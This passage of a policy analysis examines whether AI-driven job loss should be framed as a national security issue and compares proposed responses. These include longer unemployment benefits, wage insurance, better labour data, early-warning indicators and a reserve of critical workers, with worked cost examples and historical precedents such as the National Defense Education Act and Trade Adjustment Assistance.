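Secrecy is one of the main drawbacks of treating AI job loss as a security matter. Almost everything researchers know about AI and jobs comes from data and methods that other researchers could examine. This openness allowed economists to learn that the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations shrinks by about half after adjusting for education. If a security agency had produced the original estimate and classified it, ministers might have acted on the larger figure without hearing that it didn't account for education.

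Security bodies do not have to keep everything secret. The FBI publishes its cybercrime figures every year, and a government could require the same of any security body that worked on jobs. Some confidentiality might help, because chief executives who won't discuss planned job cuts in public might disclose them to an official who couldn't repeat them. But an intelligence service would add little, because statistical agencies already collect confidential answers from firms and publish only the totals.

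A security label could also turn people who complain about losing their jobs into suspects. American police have already monitored lawful opposition to data centres, and they would have more reason to do so if unemployment counted as a threat. The National Defense Education Act was a success, but it required students who took its loans to swear loyalty and to sign a statement that they did not believe in overthrowing the government. Several universities refused to take part, and Congress dropped the statement in 1962. A retraining programme justified by fear of unrest might come with similar conditions.

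Supporters can answer that police have to look for violent people whether or not a government calls unemployment a security matter, and that a law could forbid agencies from collecting information about peaceful protest. Such a law would help, but it would be easier to enforce if the agencies had no responsibility for unemployment and so no excuse to watch the unemployed.

Giving security bodies responsibility for AI job loss would also leave decisions to people who know little about labour markets. An agency staffed by hackers and linguists has no special insight into whether a 50-year-old bookkeeper needs retraining, a wage subsidy or early retirement. It could hire economists, but it would then duplicate the work of a labour ministry.

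The best argument for treating AI job loss as a national security matter is that labour ministries have the knowledge to deal with it but often lack the power. A national security council can make several departments agree on a plan, and a president is more likely to read its papers. But a president could also give that authority to an economic council, whose staff would understand wages and benefits.

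The most serious objection may be that the national security label could speed up job losses. Federation of American Scientists staff write that, when considering AI risk, national security officials may concentrate on strategic stability and military advantage, economic officials on productivity and competitiveness, and civil society groups on effects on workers. An official focused on military advantage could easily conclude that the country needs to automate faster than China and accept the resulting layoffs. SCSP's task force on work already treats national security as a reason to adopt more AI.

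The label might instead slow automation. If officials had to count mass unemployment as damage to national security, they would have a reason to slow down that they now lack, and they have already shown with hacking that they are willing to take an interest in a model before its release. But powerful companies and competition with a foreign rival push officials towards speed, and displaced workers have no comparable influence in security agencies. At least in the United States, the label seems more likely to increase automation.

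Libertarians have a broader objection, which applies to economic programmes as well as security powers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) argues in *AI's real job threat is to Washington, not workers* that fears about job loss, justified or not, can become a convenient excuse for more government intervention. CEI expects politicians to use these fears to build what it calls a "custodial administrative state" centred on a universal basic income. It cites the government's pandemic payments to households as an example of how a crisis leads to permanent support.

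That example doesn't support the conclusion very well, because the government stopped after three rounds of payments in 2020 and 2021. CEI also questions politicians' motives, but a worker who has lost her job to AI may still need help even if some politicians want a larger state for its own sake. The objection is more persuasive against security powers. Congress put a four-year limit on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent. Voters can see what a benefit costs in the public budget every year, while the use of a secret power is much harder to judge. Someone who shares CEI's distrust of government should therefore prefer wage insurance to a security programme, even if they like neither.

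### Security planning without security agencies

As a compromise, governments could borrow some methods from security planning, such as scenarios and early warning, while leaving labour and economic ministries in charge. This would keep most of the benefits of treating AI job loss as a national security matter and avoid much of the danger.

Sarma and colleagues give a good reason for handling the two risks differently. They want security policy to respond to what models can do, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Workforce policy can respond to what happens in the labour market, because no bookkeeper loses her job to a model that can do bookkeeping until an employer uses it, which is usually some time after the model becomes able to do the work.

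Kelly's proposals follow this division, although he discussed both subjects at an event about national security. He wants training for workers, with money for organisations such as unions that already do it well. He has also introduced legislation on cyber threats that would require the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting American AI systems from foreign attackers.

A scenario exercise would work much as it does in defence. A labour ministry might ask what would happen if large companies replaced 100,000 customer-service workers within six months, mostly in three cities. Officials from the treasury, the benefits agency and local government would work through the consequences week by week. They might discover that the benefit system's computers could not cope with the number of claims, or that many part-time workers would not qualify for benefits. They could fix such problems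 in advance without agreeing on how likely the scenario is.

Early warning is harder, because a badly chosen indicator can be worse than none. Those 100,000 workers would raise the national unemployment rate by only about 0.06 percentage points, so a trigger based on that rate would miss them. One based on the share of layoffs that employers blame on AI would have gone off in May 2026, when the share reached 40%, and would have seemed a mistake by October, when it was 3%. Better indicators would be benefit claims by occupation and city, and hiring of young people, since many of those affected have never had a job. It would make sense to require more than one indicator to worsen for several months before spending a lot of money.

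Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic triggers for AI abilities, partly because people disagree about what a milestone means even after a model has passed it. Triggers based on unemployment take effect only after the harm has begun. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. If job losses spread over ten years, it probably will. If AI took over a large share of office work in two years, a ministry might see the losses clearly but be unable to respond unless it had already prepared the money and the benefit system. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining could fail in that case anyway, because there might be no comparable jobs to move into.

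The middle position also needs someone with enough authority to act on the plans. Governments have often ignored forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues think using them properly will take senior-level coordination. A scenario exercise run by a junior official in a labour department could produce a report that goes unread. A finance minister or head of government would have to take part and agree in advance on who can release money when the warning signs appear.

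Security agencies would still have some work to do even if they were not responsible for unemployment. Counterintelligence officers should warn government staff who lose their jobs about foreign recruiters, and the officials who protect power grids should check that enough engineers could run the grids if the AI systems operating them failed.

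## What measures are proposed, and do they depend on the security argument?

American governments have tied employment policy to security before, though workers did not always gain much. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Committee on Economic Security in June 1934, when about a fifth of the country's workers were unemployed. The labour secretary, Frances Perkins, chaired the committee, which included no defence officials. Its report led to the Social Security Act of 1935, which set up old-age pensions and the unemployment insurance system that many current proposals would extend.

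"Security" here meant the security of households. The historian Andrew Preston argues in *Total Defense* (2025) that the modern idea of "national security" grew out of the New Deal. Roosevelt and his supporters believed that government should protect people from economic dangers they could not control, and in the late 1930s they began to argue that it should protect them from distant wars too. If Preston is right, the New Deal is a poor precedent for calling job loss a national security threat, because unemployment insurance came first and defence planners borrowed the language of security afterwards.

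The National Defense Education Act of 1958 is a better example of how a security label can bring in money. Earlier bills for federal aid to schools had failed in disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. After the Soviet satellite launch, Congress approved about a billion dollars. Stewart McClure, the Senate committee clerk who said he invented the act's title, later called it "God-awful" but thought it made the bill hard to attack. The act's student loans continued under other names until 2017, long after the Cold War ended. But the act did nothing for people whose jobs had disappeared, because it trained workers who were in short supply.

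The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 combined aid for workers with security aims. President Kennedy wanted power to cut tariffs, partly to strengthen the Western alliance against the Soviet Union, and he offered aid to workers who would lose their jobs to imports, which helped win union support. The act created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for income support and retraining. Section 232 of the act let the president restrict imports that threatened national security.

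The worker aid fared much worse than the security power. To qualify, workers had to show that they had lost their jobs mainly because of tariff cuts, and no group did so until 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the programme's authorisation lapsed in 2022 and the Labor Department stopped admitting new workers. Section 232 is still in force, and President Trump has used it for tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars.

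Evaluations of the aid disagree. In 2012, researchers at Mathematica compared participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. After four years the participants were still earning less, and the researchers put the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in 2018. He used the fact that applications were assigned largely by chance to officials, some of whom were stricter than others. Workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is more trustworthy, because workers who choose long retraining may have worse prospects to begin with, which would bias the Mathematica comparison.

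Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets like this one have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. The Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* also starts from the failure of trade aid, but concludes that help should match the size of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers free to make their own choices. The aid's first seven years support the point about speed. Proving that AI caused a job loss is usually harder than proving that imports did, so a programme only for workers displaced by AI could repeat the same mistake.

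### Better information about jobs

The cheapest proposals would collect better data. One is the Warner-Budd bill on AI use. Another is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Warner and Josh Hawley proposed in November 2025. It would require large employers to report quarterly to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had decided not to fill. The figure for unfilled jobs matters most because most of the evidence so far points to reduced hiring.

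Asking employers whether AI caused layoffs would rely on their own accounts of their motives. New York State added a question about AI to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer cited AI as a reason for at least the first several months. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests collecting facts that are easier to observe, such as how intensively firms use AI and how productive their workers are. It also proposes requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their products and what happens to jobs.

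The Bureau of Labor Statistics has recently cost about $700 million a year. Increasing its budget by 10% would cost $70 million, about as much as 780 displaced workers on median pay can together expect to lose in earnings over 20 years in a good labour market.

### Longer unemployment benefits

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, released the most detailed current plan on 23 October 2026. His bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) puts the trigger at 8.5% unemployment.

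The maximum could be longer than 52 weeks, because Wyden's bill builds on one from the year before that adds its extra weeks to the 26 most states already pay. The table follows the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
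| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

The first 13 weeks would also become available if the national rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. All of this would happen automatically, whereas in past recessions Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

With unemployment at 4.0%, about 2.6 million more people would have to be out of work to reach the 5.5% trigger, and 7.7 million more to reach 8.5%. If AI displaced the 15 million workers in Goldman Sachs' estimate within two years and each spent a year looking for work, unemployment would rise to about 8.4%, enough for 65 weeks of benefits. If the same people lost their jobs over ten years and found new ones within six months, the rate would rise to only about 4.4% and nobody would get an extra week of benefits.

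Workers displaced gradually would depend on the permanent changes in the U.S. Senate bill *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by 2028. The weekly payment would be 75% of a worker's earlier pay. States could cap it, but not below two-thirds of the state's average wage. For a bookkeeper who loses a $70,000 job in a state where average pay is $68,000, 75% of weekly pay is $1,010, but the state could cap her payment at $872. At that cap, she would receive about $22,700 over 26 weeks. In recent years Florida has paid at most $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks, which comes to $3,300.

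The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people whom unemployment insurance does not cover. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, and included people entering the labour force for the first time. This is one of the few proposals that would help graduates who have not found a first job. It would cost $650 million for every 100,000 people who drew the full amount.

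A third part of the bill, called Transition Wages, would support workers while they retrain after losing their jobs to technological change. Blake reports that this support could last up to 26 extra weeks, but also cites a Roll Call account that puts the limit at two years. Officials would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology, the kind of test that kept workers out of trade aid.

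Extra weeks of unemployment benefits do not help people who never apply. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites an analysis of 2026 data in which benefit claims did not rise when unemployment did, and lists the difficulty of enrolling among the limits on participation. One remedy, proposed in Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), is to have unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Union-linked funds already pay unemployment benefits in Sweden and Denmark. An employer might reasonably object to giving unions a public role that helps them recruit members.

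Paying $872 a week for 26 weeks would cost about $23 billion for every extra million people who claimed it. Wyden proposes to raise money for worker assistance by taxing data centre operators and ending several of their tax breaks (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that employers' contributions to some existing programmes rise when they lay people off, but often only up to a cap, so a company that dismisses thousands may not pay the full cost. Removing the cap would make layoffs more expensive, but it might also make firms more reluctant to hire people such as new graduates, because they would have to pay more if they later laid them off.

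Blake thought the bill had poor prospects because Democrats lacked a Senate majority. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and will take control in January 2027. The president could still veto the bill.

### Insurance against lower pay

Unemployment benefits stop when somebody finds a job, even a much worse one. Wage insurance pays part of the difference:

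payment = share replaced × (old pay − new pay), up to a limit

If the bookkeeper finds a $50,000 job after six months, she would earn $20,000 a year less than before, and a scheme that replaces half of the difference would pay her $10,000 a year. The old trade programme had such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over whose new pay was no more than $50,000. It paid at most $10,000 over two years, so her payments would run out after the first year. With a limit of $10,000 a year, she would get $20,000 over the two years.

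| | $10,000 limit in total | $10,000 limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost in six months without work | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Pay lost in the next two years | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Unemployment benefits under Wyden's bill | $22,700 | $22,700 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss that remains | $42,300 | $32,300 |

Even the more generous version leaves her with over 40% of the loss, before tax. She would also get nothing for lower pay after the second year, although Jacobson and his co-authors found that such losses last much longer. The trade programme also had strict age and pay limits, so she would have received nothing if she had been 49 or if her new job had paid $51,000.

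Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has argued for wage insurance for more than two decades. In 2005 he and two colleagues estimated that replacing half of long-serving workers' lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year, would cost roughly $3.5 billion annually, or about $25 per American worker. Brookings (2016) summarised his reasoning that the payments encourage people to stay in the labour force and are largest for those who lose most. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) presents transition insurance as a way to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. Costs would rise quickly if that disruption were severe. If a million people a year had the same loss as the bookkeeper, payments would total $10 billion in the first year and $20 billion a year from then on.

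Wage insurance may recoup some of its cost. Anthropic cites American research on the trade programme which found that wage insurance got people back to work sooner, and that lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts covered its cost. But it notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A payment that makes a $50,000 job worth $60,000 encourages people to take the job quickly, though a few might have found a better one by waiting.

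### Plans for much higher unemployment

Anthropic's proposals depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them, and investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would add longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job. If unemployment passed historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and a universal basic income, though it does not yet advocate either.

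A basic income of $1,000 a month for 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government now collects in taxes. That would be very hard to afford unless AI had made the economy much larger. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) also separates temporary insurance from a lasting income guarantee. If AI raised unemployment only briefly, displaced workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The guarantee would matter if unemployment became widespread and lasting, when encouraging people to look for work would achieve less.

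Anthropic's most drastic idea is to support rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers once unemployment reaches 10%, as long as these apply to every firm. The economic argument is that slower adoption may leave the country better off if people lose jobs faster than the economy can absorb them and governments cannot compensate them well. But the threshold is high, which suits a company that sells AI, and about 10 million more Americans would already be out of work by the time it was reached. Officials would also still have to work out which layoffs AI had caused.

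### Methods borrowed from security and emergency planning

Price's proposed reserve of critical workers is more like a military reserve than a jobs programme. Price thinks policymakers should make the country less vulnerable to wrong predictions about the labour market, rather than try to predict it. For essential occupations, this means paying for training, preserving knowledge and keeping skills in practice even after AI has taken over much of the work.

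Suppose a government recruited 10,000 former control engineers, nurses and programmers as reservists, and paid each of them $2,000 a week for two weeks of practice a year. Their pay would total $40 million a year. That would maintain existing skills for a while, but the reservists would age, and new ones would need somewhere to learn. Employing 1,000 beginners at $70,000 a year would cost another $70 million annually, and they might need five years to become useful. Reservists would also have to practice on the systems in use at the time, because an engineer who last ran a power network ten years earlier could do more harm than good in an emergency.

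Early-warning systems could borrow from cyber incident reporting. A 2022 American law set a 72-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, so that officials can warn other operators before the same attackers reach them. A labour version might require large employers to report within a month of cutting 50 jobs in one occupation or ending graduate recruitment. Officials could add up the reports by city and occupation and tell benefit offices where to expect more claims. Public agencies would be the main users of these warnings, because an insurer can't protect its claims staff by learning that a competitor has replaced its own.

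Part of this system already exists. Since 1988, American employers with at least 100 workers have generally had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but the law does not require notice when employers simply hire fewer people. Anthropic also proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects in each industry, test whether institutions such as benefit offices could cope, and identify early signals that should lead to action. The proposal models this unit on the president's Council of Economic Advisers rather than on an intelligence agency.

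### Which measures need the security argument?

A measure depends on the security argument if it can be justified only by the belief that job loss endangers the state or its essential services. Most of these measures are easy to justify without that belief. Wyden defends his bill as "wage security" for families, and a laid-off bookkeeper needs an income whether or not unemployment leads to unrest.

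Some supporters use the security argument anyway. Gina Raimondo told the Associated Press that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Her warning is close to Marco Rubio's, but the organisation she runs, RAISE US, has over $500 million for education and training. That would give 100,000 workers a useful $5,000 each, but 15 million workers only $33 each. Anthropic, which supports RAISE US, notes that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, while shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

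Raimondo also supports Senator Kelly's plan to pay for worker programmes with money from the AI industry. In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), she says the country cannot win the global competition in AI if it leaves workers behind. Most of the other supporters quoted there talk about fairness and good jobs. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also refers to winning the AI race, but its first step is to modernise training, which could help workers even if America lost.

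The security argument matters more for deciding who gets help first. Long-serving workers tend to lose the most pay, so a programme meant to compensate for harm would give them priority. In Brazil, young and recently hired workers accounted for the whole rise in crime after layoffs. A government worried mainly about disorder would therefore spend more on those workers, and might neglect a 58-year-old who had lost far more pay but was unlikely to break the law.

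| Measure | Needs the security argument? | Worth having if AI job losses stay small? |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and hiring | No | Yes |
| Higher regular unemployment benefits | No | Yes, for people laid off for any reason |
| Automatic extra weeks | No | Yes, they cost little until unemployment rises |
| Jobseeker's allowance | No | Yes, though some recipients would have found work anyway |
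| Wage insurance | No | Probably, if the American results hold up |
| Aid only for workers displaced by AI | No | Doubtful, with costly checks for few people |
| Early warning of layoffs and hiring freezes | No | Yes, if reporting is simple |
| Reserve of critical workers | Yes, to keep essential services running | Only where those services depend on AI |
| Limits on the pace of displacement | Not in Anthropic's version | No |

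The case for the reserve depends on the claim that lost skills could leave essential services exposed, not that unemployed people will become violent. The reserve could therefore be worthwhile even if very few people lost their jobs, provided those people had kept the electricity supply running.

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely, so measures that would help workers in any case have an advantage. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who studied what several AI scenarios would mean for the federal budget, think such measures would be especially valuable. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason", and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers simple fixes to new schemes designed around AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for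 dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now, even though the size of the losses is uncertain.

Higher benefits have drawbacks even if AI job losses never come, since taxpayers or employers must pay for them and some people may search less hard for work. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits had little effect on how hard people searched in the 2008 recession and the pandemic, but jobs were scarce for much of that time. The effect could be larger when unemployment is at 4%, which is a good reason to make the extra weeks of benefits depend on the unemployment rate.
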